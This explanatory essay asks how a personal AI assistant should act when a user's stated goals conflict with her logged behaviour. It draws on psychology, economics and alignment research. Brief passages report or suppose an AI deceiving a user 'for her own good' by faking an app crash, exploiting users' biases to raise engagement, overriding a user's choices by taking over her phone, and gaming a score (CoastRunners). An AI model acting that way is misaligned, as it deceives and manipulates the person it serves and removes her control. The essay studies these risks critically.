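# When an AI assistant serves the person you say you want to be: conflicts between stated ideals and actual behaviour

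## The problem: a person's ideal, their behaviour, and an assistant that sees both

An AI assistant that works for one person over weeks or months learns about them from what they say about their goals and from what they do. The two often conflict. People say they will save money or get up earlier, then don't, and an assistant with access to their accounts and calendar has a record of what they said and what they did. How it should act in these cases is a question in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals they ought to pursue. Answering it also draws on much older work in psychology, economics and philosophy.

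Suppose a user named Ana tells her assistant one evening that she wants to write fiction every morning and watch less than 30 minutes of short video a day. Over the next two weeks, the assistant records that she writes on only two mornings and watches an average of 95 minutes of video a day. At 7 a.m. on the fifteenth day, she asks it to queue more videos.

The request is small and affects nobody else, and most software would carry it out. The situation is awkward because the same person set the goal and made the request, and the assistant has fourteen days of evidence about which one the person usually follows.

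### Preferences, lapses and paternalism

Ana's stated ideal self is the person she described that first evening, the one she says she wants to be, with the goals and habits that go with it. Her observed behaviour is only the part of what she does that the assistant can see, so the count of two mornings is wrong if she also writes in a paper notebook on the train.

Economists make a related distinction between stated preferences, which a person reports, and revealed preferences, which an observer infers from the person's choices. Ana says she prefers writing to video, but judging by the log, she seems to prefer video. The word "revealed" slightly overstates how directly choices show preferences, because someone has to infer them, and there are different families of models for people whose choices are inconsistent.

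An ideal preference is what a person would like to want, as opposed to what they feel drawn to now. At 7 a.m. Ana feels drawn to the videos, but she would like to feel drawn to writing. Philosophers call a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. In ordinary speech, "I want to write in the mornings" can mean either that she feels like writing or that she wishes she did.

If Ana still holds her goal and watches the videos anyway, she has had a lapse, which philosophers call akrasia or weakness of will. If she has decided over the fortnight that fiction is not for her, she has changed her mind, but the log might look exactly the same. An assistant that guesses wrong may nag her about a goal she has given up, or stop helping her with one she still holds. Overriding or steering her choice for her own good would be paternalism, and pretending that the video app had crashed is a clear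 example.

### The actual self, the ideal self and the ought self

Psychologists had terms for this kind of gap long before AI assistants existed. *Self-Discrepancy* (Higgins, 1987) distinguishes three domains of the self. The actual self consists of the attributes someone believes a person has. The ideal self consists of the attributes someone would like the person to have. The ought self consists of the attributes someone thinks the person should have as a matter of duty.

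The "someone" in each definition can be the person themselves or a significant other, such as a parent, a spouse or a close friend. Three domains and two standpoints make six combinations. People often shorten these to who I am, who I want to be and who others expect me to be, which covers only three of them. Ana's ought self includes duties she sets herself, such as answering colleagues before nine, as well as those her family sets her. Her mother also has an ideal self for Ana, perhaps as a lawyer. One of Higgins's examples is the conflict some women have between their wish for a professional career and other people's belief that they ought to be housewives.

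The stated ideal self is closest to the ideal self from the person's own standpoint. But users do not usually say whether a goal is an ideal or an obligation. When Ana says "I should be writing every morning", she could just as easily be describing an obligation she picked up from a writing group.

The theory ties different feelings to the two gaps. Higgins links falling short of an ideal, which means the absence of something good, to disappointment, dissatisfaction and sadness. He links falling short of an ought, which means the presence of something bad such as blame or punishment, to fear and restlessness. He cites correlational and experimental evidence for these links. The theory also predicts that a gap hurts more when it is more accessible, meaning it comes to mind more readily. An assistant that opened each day by showing Ana her 95 minutes would make the gap highly accessible. According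 to the theory, this could leave her gloomy if she had measured herself against her ideal self, or anxious if she had measured herself against her ought self.

### Six things an assistant might align with

The assistant still has to decide what to do at 7 a.m. The usual starting point is the list of things an AI system might align with in Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel, of the AI company DeepMind, mostly considers the simple case of one person and one agent, which is Ana's case. The list has six entries, and each one after the first is meant to fix a fault in the one before.

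If the target is *instructions*, the assistant does what Ana tells it to do, and she has just told it to queue videos. Gabriel worries that an assistant with this target would take instructions too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he got exactly that. A program trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled collecting points and never finished the race. Similarly, Ana might ask for "more videos" and get six hours of them.

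An assistant that follows *expressed intentions* does what Ana means instead. It would probably assume she wants a handful of clips to go with breakfast, and queue those. But Ana has two intentions, one from this morning and one from two weeks ago. Gabriel, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, notes that intentions belong to larger plans, which are typically partial, with details to fill in later. "Write every morning" leaves the half hour after waking open, so the request may or may not conflict with her plan. Gabriel also points out that even clearly expressed intentions can be irrational or misinformed.

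Following *revealed preferences* would take the assistant furthest from what she said. Since the log shows more video than writing, the assistant would queue the clips. Before long it would have them ready without being asked, and it might clear the unused writing hour from her calendar. The approach has merits, since it uses data the assistant already has, can respond in real time, and has been studied thoroughly by welfare economists. Gabriel objects that it is unclear why such preferences should have any authority over what an AI does. Many sets of goals fit the same behaviour. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, or because they heavily discount the future. They also scale down their wants to fit what has been available to them, so someone who has never had a free morning may have stopped wishing for one.

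*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which applies Gabriel's list to assistants, likewise says that clicking a link need not benefit the person who clicks or reflect what they value. It adds that existing alignment work still tends to rely heavily on preferences of this kind.

Gabriel's next candidate is *informed preferences*: what Ana would want if she were rational and had the facts. Here the assistant has to estimate what she would ask for with the 22 hours in plain view, and with a fair idea of how she will feel at noon. Perhaps she would ask it to hold the videos until evening. Perhaps she wouldn't. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end whatever, including a self-destructive one. The assistant must also apply some corrective filter to the choices it observes, and someone has to decide what the filter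 corrects. (Gabriel's abstract calls these "ideal preferences", but they are not the same as what a person would like to want. Ana could be perfectly informed, prefer the videos, and still wish that she didn't.)

An assistant that served her *interests or well-being* would do what is objectively best for her. The goods Gabriel mentions include physical health, education, social relationships, self-worth and autonomy. The assistant might refuse the queue on these grounds. It might equally conclude that Ana needs another hour of sleep rather than fiction or video, in which case her stated ideal would play no part in the decision, just as it played none under revealed preferences. But because autonomy is one of these goods, the assistant would still have some reason to let her choose.

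The last target is *values*: the assistant does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Gabriel likes this target partly because it can combine a person's own direction with fixed limits, as in John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they harm somebody else. Under that principle, Ana gets her videos. If the assistant is to follow Ana's own values, the answer depends on what they are. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel defines the term too vaguely to put into practice. It proposes treating values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental", and asking people about choices they made by such criteria. For Ana, the two mornings when she wrote could then be more informative than the twelve when she didn't.

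The list has no separate entry for the person Ana says she wants to be. That ideal can count as a standing instruction, an intention or a statement of her values, and what the assistant owes her depends on which. Gabriel concludes by favouring principles that combine the six elements, then asks how a society whose members disagree about morality could choose such principles fairly. This doesn't settle Ana's case, because her disagreement is with herself.

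### Personal agents in 2026

A chatbot that only answered questions could hardly have had this problem, because it had no log to consult and no queue to fill. That has changed quickly. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI introduced Dots, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe as always-on agents. The user gives a Dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. A month later OpenAI began a test in which Dots text their users unprompted. At first, individual subscribers needed a plan costing at least $100 a month. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported on 2 December that OpenAI had made Dots available on its $20 plan, and that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through any accounts the user gives them access to.

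Meta's rival agent, Muse, comes even closer to Ana's situation. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it turns long-term goals into action plans, remembers details a person mentioned only once and makes suggestions without waiting for a request. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Muse checks with its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. This is a sensible safeguard against an agent acting without authority, but it does little for Ana because she would say yes at 7 a.m.

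These products have access to much of the evidence in her story. Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that both can read emails and calendar events. Some agents report phone notifications too. In *Profoundly Proactive*, Siegler (2026) says the new assistants monitor a user's inbox, calendar and to-do list and work out what to nudge the user about. Siegler thinks this proactivity is what will make them succeed, but warns that users will switch off an assistant that nudges too much.

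The assistant's record of what a person says they want comes from conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains how ChatGPT now builds a memory of each user from past chats, and sets out what good memory should do. If a user mentions being vegetarian, ChatGPT should act consistently with that from then on. It should also keep what it remembers up to date. These two aims are easy to reconcile for a diet or a travel date, but they may conflict when a user who said they want to write every morning has written on only two mornings in a fortnight.

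The companies have also promised help with the ideal itself. On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*, which looked forward to everyone having an AI that helps them achieve their goals, be a better friend and "grow to become the person you aspire to be". It would run on devices such as glasses that see what the wearer sees and hear what the wearer hears. Such an assistant would have information about both the wearer's aspirations and their daily behaviour, but the letter doesn't cover what should happen when the two don't match.

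Zuckerberg's longer essay of August 2026, *The Future is for Everyone*, argues that what makes a life go best has "no single objective answer", so each person should decide for themselves. This seems to rule out an assistant that serves Ana's objective interests against her will, but it doesn't settle whether the decision that counts is the one she made that first evening or the one she made at 7 a.m. The essay also drew an objection to the whole project from Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self and thinks such agents will have people "delegate things that other people savor" (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*).

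### The questions that follow

Academic work has begun to treat this conflict as a problem in its own right. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) describes what it calls the Anchoring Problem, which faces AI advisors that try to help people by those people's own standards. Such an advisor can keep adjusting to the user's current aspirational self, or it can hold on to the values the user started with. The aspirational self may be vague, romanticised or contradictory, and it usually changes over time.

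For Ana and her assistant, the problem breaks down into these questions:

1. What do two mornings of writing and 95 minutes of video a day show about Ana's goals, and what do they hide?
2. What does her statement on that first evening show, and what does it leave out?
3. How can an assistant build one picture of her from both her words and her conduct?
4. Does the person she wants to be have any authority over the person who is asking for videos?
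5. How could anyone tell whether she has lapsed or changed her mind?
6. What can the assistant actually do when her ideal and her behaviour conflict?
7. Why does training an AI on people's approval favour the wish of the moment?
8. How might an assistant come to replace Ana's idea of a good life with its own?

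## What behaviour shows about a person's goals, and what it hides

Anyone who concludes from Ana's log that she prefers video to writing is assuming that people choose what they prefer, apart from occasional random slips. Random slips cancel out over enough mornings. But if Ana slips in the same direction nearly every morning, a longer log only makes the assistant more confident in the wrong answer.

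### Present bias

One well-studied slip of this kind is present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate costs and benefits. The standard economic model leaves it out by assuming that costs and benefits lose the same fraction of their value with each day of delay. A person in that model may be impatient, but she keeps to her plans, because each passing day increases the weight of future costs and benefits by the same factor, so whichever was larger stays larger.

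Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) adds to ordinary discounting a penalty for any reward that isn't immediate. The weights on successive periods are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, where δ is the ordinary discount for one period of delay and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the extra penalty. Delaying an immediate reward by one period multiplies its value by βδ, while each further period of delay multiplies it only by δ. Laibson calls this "quasi-hyperbolic" because it approximates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and later of people.

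Suppose a writing session takes Ana 6 units of effort and brings her 8 units of satisfaction later. Not writing is worth zero. Let δ be 1, since ordinary discounting hardly matters over a day, and let β be 0.6, the value Laibson uses to plot his curve. The evening before, the effort and satisfaction are both in the future, so both are weighted by 0.6, and writing is worth 0.6 × (8 − 6) = +1.2. Ana sincerely plans to write. At 7 a.m., the effort is immediate and counts in full, but the satisfaction is still weighted by 0.6. Writing is now worth −6 + 0.6 × 8 = −1.2, so she watches the videos instead. She learned nothing new about writing overnight, and the effort and satisfaction it involves haven't changed.

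The same numbers may explain why she wrote on two of the mornings. At 7 a.m. the satisfaction is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 to her, so she writes whenever the effort is below 4.8. It might have been that low on those two mornings because she had slept well or had stopped the day before in the middle of an easy scene. Two mornings out of fourteen would then show how often writing was easy, but little about how much she values having written.

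A person with no present bias who gets only 5 units of satisfaction from writing also watches videos in the morning, because her sum is −6 + 5 = −1. Her log could be identical to Ana's. But her sum was also −1 the evening before, so she never planned to write. The two people differ only in what they choose ahead of time, which a record of mornings doesn't include.

There is good evidence that people reverse themselves like this. Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, reports an experiment by Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman in which people chose from 24 light and serious films. When choosing for the same night, 66% picked a light film, compared with 37% for the following Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that. In another experiment, which Laibson ran with colleagues, 60% of very thirsty people preferred some juice immediately to twice as much in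 five minutes. When the researchers moved both options twenty minutes into the future, only 30% chose the smaller drink. A study of gym members found that their payments didn't match their attendance. They paid $75 a month on average and went four times, or about $19 a visit, when they could have paid $10 at the door. An observer who saw only the payments would think they exercised often.

The typical value of β is less certain. Laibson and two co-authors estimated it at 0.70, with a standard error of 0.11, from data on household wealth, credit-card debt and spending. That is close to Ana's 0.6, but it describes how households handle money from year to year, so it doesn't measure how people feel about writing at breakfast.

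Present bias also makes it harder to say what we could learn from a log. Laibson treats a present-biased person as a sequence of selves, as is standard in economics. Each self is in control for one period and has its own ranking of the options. Ana's evening and morning rankings are both hers, but the log records only her morning self's choices, because that self was always in charge when the videos were available.

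### Why a longer session may be a worse one

How long a person spends on something is a common measure of how much she likes it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show when this measure fails. It starts with a guest at a party who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will move it out of reach.

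Their model concerns an online platform that shows users a stream of posts or videos. They assume that the platform aims only to make its users happy, which sets aside the usual explanation that companies profit from wasted time. Its only handicap is that it can observe what users do but not how much they benefit. The model is therefore also a fair description of a well-meaning assistant. The authors mention a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed on the user's behalf. Without further information, the plug-in too would have to favour whatever the user engages with most.

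The user in the model has two decision-making systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 looks ahead and weighs the whole session. Four numbers describe what happens:

- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The authors call p "moreishness".
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. A high q means that the user's real interest lasts a long time.
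- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever the user could have done with the same time.

A session falls into two phases. In the first, Ana still wants to watch. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item gives her a net gain of v − W. Then she has had enough, but she can't necessarily stop, because system 2 gets a say only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. The second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them is worth nothing to her and costs her W. Putting the two phases together:

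- average length of a session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- average net value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Before any of this, Ana uses system 2 to decide whether to open the app. She takes system 1's habits into account and stays away if the expected net value of opening it is negative.

Let v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9. The first phase then lasts ten items, and she gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in total. The length of the second phase depends on how moreish the clips are.

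| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Net value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 (about 0.83) | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none (19 if she opened the app) | 0 (−4 if she opened the app) |

As p goes from 0.5 to 0.8, sessions grow from 11 items to 14 and their value to Ana drops from 4 to 1. A platform that took longer sessions as a sign of happier users would think it was doing well and keep making its clips more moreish. At p = 5/6, sessions are longest and worth nothing to her, and beyond that she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, engagement is highest exactly where the user's net benefit is zero. They think this may explain why the people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. In the model, Ana would still enjoy ten clips, but she deletes the app because she has realised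 that she can't watch ten without a serious risk of watching nineteen. Her assistant might wrongly suppose that she had lost interest in video.

Longer sessions can also leave the user better off. If p stays at 0.5 and q rises from 0.9 to about 0.923, Ana's real interest lasts 13 items instead of 10. Sessions again grow from 11 items to 14, but now their value rises from 4 to 5.5. Nobody could tell this improvement from the change that cut the value to 1 by looking at session length alone. Moreishness and value can also rise together, since a clip that grabs people may be a better clip, and then some increase in moreishness benefits the user. The paper also notes that time spent can be a poor measure of benefit even without impulsiveness, since a series of long instructional videos may hold people longer than one short video that would have taught them the same thing.

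The platform needs other evidence to tell these cases apart, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds. It can ask users how satisfied they were and check whether satisfaction rises or falls with session length. It can track how often users visit as well as how long they stay, because long sessions with fewer visits suggest moreish content. It can also insert a break, after which a user who still wants more will carry on and one who was only stuck will tend to leave. Ana's assistant could do all of this, and it could pause after the tenth clip more easily than a platform that competes for her attention. But if it queues clips back to back, it works like autoplay, which raises p in the model.

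The model is theoretical, and the authors don't fit it to data from any real platform. They mention experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy, and some were happier, as one would expect from the model when content is very moreish. A more important limit is that they openly assume system 2's preferences are the person's actual preferences. The equations would work just as well if one assumed instead that the impulsive system was the real Ana and that the forward-looking one reflected pressure she had absorbed from her writing group.

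### Behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer, however clever, cannot in general infer a person's goals from their behaviour without such an assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts that nobody can observe directly. The reward function assigns a value to every action in every situation and represents what she wants. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her reasoning, habits and biases. Together they produce her policy, which is what she does in each situation. The observer sees the policy and tries to infer the two parts from it. To give the observer every advantage, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it already knows the whole policy, so it can predict everything she does and would learn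 nothing more by watching her.

Even so, every possible reward function fits the observed policy, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces that policy anyway. Any account of what Ana wants is therefore consistent with everything she does, provided one adds a suitable account of how she fails to get it.

Most of these accounts are silly, but three of the silliest matter to the argument. In the first, Ana wants nothing and acts purely out of routine. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she is doing at each moment, and always succeeds. In the third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and always picks the worst option. All three predict her log as accurately as the sensible account, in which she wants to write stories and has a present bias.

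Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. By this measure, Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, favours the silly explanations. Any explanation that reproduces Ana's behaviour has to contain at least the information in that behaviour, and the three silly ones contain almost nothing else. The razor also doesn't separate a goal from its opposite. If we reverse the sensible explanation twice, so that Ana hates writing and her planner pursues the opposite of whatever she wants, the two reversals cancel out. Her behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer.

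These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign, but one could contrive a language in which the sensible account was the shortest. The last step of the argument, that the sensible account is more complicated than the silly ones, is a conjecture with some support but no proof. One supporting argument is that a sensible account has to state how strong each bias is in each setting. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, can shift what people will pay for something, and they seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many such details. People also disagree, between cultures and within them, about what counts as irrational, and individuals change their minds when they hear the opposing argument.

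Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues on agents that can't trust their information about rewards. Whatever such an agent does, for some reward function it falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst possible agent would. If every reward function fits Ana's behaviour, the assistant can't rule out that hers is one on which it does this badly.

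Ana's statement to the assistant about what she wants is also behaviour, so a complete policy already includes it, along with what she would say to any question. Her statement helps only if the assistant assumes that people who say they want to write usually do want to. That assumption is very reasonable, but the assistant cannot infer it from her behaviour alone.

People read one another's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly sensible behaviour looks like, and which nobody could have learned from observation alone. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives some examples: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and this is not a good thing;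 moral values matter more than tastes. Such rules seem too obvious to write down, and Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand.

The process behind a choice may also help reveal a person's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money, and think she will win because her cards are good. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and think she will lose because he looks so confident. If someone could read the procedure in her head and see whether she had relied on her cards or his face, her goal would be much clearer. But that would require knowing what each part of the procedure represents, which is a hard problem when the procedure runs in a brain.

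### Inferring goals by modelling particular biases

The result rules out inferring goals from behaviour without assumptions, so the practical course is to choose good assumptions and state them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) had already shown how this might work. One of its examples is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program could predict very well when this person will next smoke and still be wrong about what they value.

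Their program takes as input the route a simulated person walks across a small map to find lunch. It tests many combinations of possible facts about the walker: how much they value each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how steeply they discount future rewards, and how random their choices are. It calculates how probable the observed route would be under each combination, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is given the route. It divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the discounting. Like Laibson's formula, this produces plans that the walker reverses when a reward is close.

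The program also models whether the walker foresees these reversals. A "naive" walker sets off for the Vegetarian Cafe by the shortest route, which passes a Donut Store, and ends up eating donuts. A "sophisticated" walker with the same tastes knows this would happen and takes a longer route to avoid the store. From the naive route, the program infers either that the walker is acting largely at random or that they like the cafe only a little more than the donuts. Someone who preferred donuts all along could have gone to a branch nearer to where they started, and someone who liked the cafe far more would have walked past the store.

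In one test, the program is given data on three lunches. The walker eats at the Donut Store twice and once takes a longer route to the Vegetarian Cafe. Counting meals would favour donuts two to one, but the program gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the cafe, because the detour makes little sense for someone who simply likes donuts. When 50 people saw the same three lunches, 54% also chose the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the figure is compatible with an even split, but it does show that people don't just count meals.

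Charging her phone in the kitchen overnight, or moving the video app off her home screen, would be Ana's equivalent of the detour. Opening the manuscript at 7 a.m. and drifting away ten minutes later would be more like the naive walker's route. A log of only daily totals doesn't show these patterns, so an assistant that infers goals from behaviour should keep the order of events.

Evans and colleagues also found that how people explain a route depends on what they already know. Judges who had seen the walker go to the Vegetarian Cafe on two earlier days rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation when the walker then ended up at the Donut Store. Judges without this background were more inclined to think that the walker didn't know about the nearer Donut Store or preferred the farther one. People seem to recognise a lapse more easily once they have some idea of the goal.

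The method depends on which explanations the program can consider. Evans and colleagues included false beliefs, one form of discounting and random error, and nearly everything the program concluded had to come from that list. Suppose Ana watches videos because writing alone in a silent flat makes her lonely. A program that cannot represent loneliness would attribute her behaviour to steep discounting or a taste for video, perhaps with high confidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the list is a set of normative assumptions, and so is the decision to treat the discounting as a fault in her planning rather than as part of what she wants. Evans and colleagues tested their program against human judgement, which shares many of these assumptions, and they list finding a better standard as a priority for future work.

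### People who act with the algorithm in mind

All these methods assume that people would act the same way if no system were learning from them. But people who know that a system is learning from them may change what they do in order to teach it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for this with a music player they had built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the results of 657, each of whom listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and told a third nothing about how it worked. The player chose every song at random, so the groups differed only in what they believed.

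People who thought likes mattered pressed "like" or "dislike" 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. The researchers had also told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These participants pressed the two buttons 3.6 more times than the others and moved on from songs sooner, apparently giving up some enjoyment now for better suggestions later.

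Cen and colleagues argue that the participants can't just have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. People in the listening-time group used the like and dislike buttons less than people who had been told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention those buttons. They seem to have arrived with a theory of how such systems work and then revised it.

In a survey after the experiment, about 47% of respondents described trying to influence the recommendations on their own accounts. That figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers, and its counts varied a good deal from run to run. One person disliked a particular Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others browse in private mode or keep several accounts so that a passing curiosity doesn't take over their feed. The experiment involved music, where little is at stake, and can't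 show how many individuals behaved strategically. No one knows yet whether these efforts get people better recommendations.

Ana has more reason to do this than a music listener, since her assistant may act on what it learns. If she fears that it will drop her writing goal after another bad week, she might open the manuscript at seven and leave it open while she watches videos on another device. If she wants fewer cooking clips, she may skip one she would have enjoyed. Her log would then show more writing or less interest in cooking than there really is. She would start doing this only once she understood how the assistant used the log, so a change in the figures might reflect only a change in what she believes about the assistant.

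### What a system can do with a person's biases

A system that infers goals in the way Evans and colleagues propose has to learn a person's biases, and somebody could use that knowledge against her. Gorman and Armstrong simulated this danger with a system that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day and scores a point whenever the user watches to the end. Five features of each video, such as genre and storyline, relate to the user's preferences. Another five, such as cliffhangers, exploit the user's irrationalities. The more closely a video matches the user on both sets of features, the more likely the user is to finish it. But only the match with preferences benefits the user, and a video that matches them poorly is worse for the user than doing something else.

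Researchers compared four systems designed to get videos watched. One started with information about the user's preferences, one with information about the user's irrationalities, one with both and one with neither. A fifth system, which they called aligned, picked the video that best suited the user's preferences. People finished about 77% of the videos from the system that had both kinds of information, but it left them worse off than if they had never used it, with an average reward of about −2.4. They finished only 46% of the aligned system's videos, with an average reward of about +3.

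The system that started with information only about users' irrationalities was the most harmful at first, because it could only use tricks. It improved somewhat as it learned what users liked. The system that started with information only about their preferences did the least harm of the four, then got worse as it learned which tricks worked. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowledge of people's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of their values, and that an AI should learn values directly instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour. This counts against the approach of Evans and colleagues, which learns both together.

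The simulation supports that advice only in part. It was built on the assumption that the tricks would be worth nothing to users, so it was bound to show that exploiting them does no good. The results also depended on each system's goal, not only on its knowledge. The system that knew both preferences and irrationalities had all the knowledge that the aligned system used, but it still left users worse off because its goal was to get videos watched. Even so, a good goal today doesn't make the knowledge safe to hold. If Ana's assistant worked out that she writes whenever the effort falls below 4.8, it could suggest an easy scene for the morning. A company that wanted her to watch more could use the same figure to work out when she was easiest to distract.

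Even an assistant that gains nothing from Ana watching videos might use such knowledge in a way she wouldn't like. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that tries to achieve a person's goals as fully as possible. If the person pursues those goals badly, the agent can achieve them more fully by taking over. Ana's phone, for example, could stop playing videos before noon, whatever she says. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as the darker side of the argument that a robot shouldn't always obey an irrational human, and they admit that their mathematics doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

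## What stated goals show, and what they leave out

Ana's log doesn't include the choices she makes ahead of time, and her statement to the assistant was one of these. That statement is good evidence of what she wanted when no videos were waiting. But people make mistakes both when they describe what they want and when they act, and the mistakes differ.

### Choices compared with written instructions

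Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI agent learns more about a person from their choices or from their own description of what they want. They analysed results from 267 American adults recruited online, after excluding six who wrote useless instructions and 23 who had pasted text in. Each person first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. Then, while still able to look back at those choices, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang gave the early choices to one copy of Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.5 and the written instructions to another, and had both predict the new choices.

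Participants had a reason to write good instructions, because their bonus might depend on a choice an agent made for them. They didn't know that Ellis and Huang would use the participants' new choices to score the agents, so they had no reason to make those choices match their instructions.

The agent with the early choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, compared with 71% for the agent with the instructions and 65% for an agent that knew nothing about the person. The difference between the first two is statistically significant but small. Two early choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to catch inconsistencies. With choices from two easy questions, the agent got only 68% right, presumably because most people answer those questions the same way.

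Choices were the better guide for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, and the rest were ties. Choices had the biggest advantage for people who often showed a particular kind of inconsistency. For example, many people prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40. When both probabilities are divided by four, to a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40, many of the same people switch to the $40. (The probabilities come from the experiment, but the amounts are only for illustration.) According to standard economic theory, they shouldn't switch. Each such inconsistency was associated with a 4.1-point drop in accuracy for the agent with the instructions and a 2.6-point drop for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more parts and are therefore harder to put into words.

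They attribute most of the overall gap to the difficulty of writing instructions. When they had Claude write instructions based on each person's 13 early choices, an agent using those instructions scored 73%, about the same as the agent given the choices themselves. So these preferences could be described usefully, but most people didn't manage it. Participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546.

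People also didn't know which source served them better. Ellis and Huang asked each participant which of the two agents should choose for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which isn't significantly better than chance. An assistant that asked Ana whether to go by her words or her log might not get a useful answer.

When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but the two models differed when a single agent had both sources and the sources conflicted. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these conflicts and GPT in 49%, though the conflicts weren't exactly the same for both models. Ellis and Huang think the difference fits how the companies train their models, because they believe Anthropic's method gives more priority to a user's stated goals, but they didn't test this. Two assistants with the same evidence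 about Ana might therefore treat her differently, and she would have no easy way to find out why.

The experiment can't show whether a stated ideal deserves any weight when it conflicts with behaviour, because its measure of success was what people chose later. By that measure, an assistant that predicted another fortnight of videos from Ana's log would probably score well, and one that relied on what she said she wanted would score badly, even if she regretted every clip. Ellis and Huang leave such cases to future research. They note that present bias, or a wish to look good, can make people's choices differ from what they say, and that their true preferences may then be unclear.

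People's stated goals sometimes seem to be a better guide than their behaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their flaws, points out that people say they want accurate information, yet falsehoods spread farther and faster online than the truth because people choose to share them. An AI trained to predict what people share would predict their later choices well, but it would also give them more of the false information they say they don't want.

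### How people misdescribe what they want

The simplest problem is that people leave things out. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. Similarly, Ana didn't say whether "every morning" includes Sundays, or whether an hour spent planning a plot counts as writing. An assistant can ask about gaps like these.

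Asking works less well when people don't know why they want something, or would rather not say. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that people explaining when they wanted AI help with emails often mentioned quality and a personal touch, but neither predicted which emails they actually wanted help with. The paper attributes this to people giving reasons that sound professional rather than saying they want to avoid effort. Similarly, Ana might say that she wants to watch less video because it ruins her concentration, when she is really bothered by her sister teasing her about it. An assistant that suggested concentration exercises wouldn't address what bothers her.

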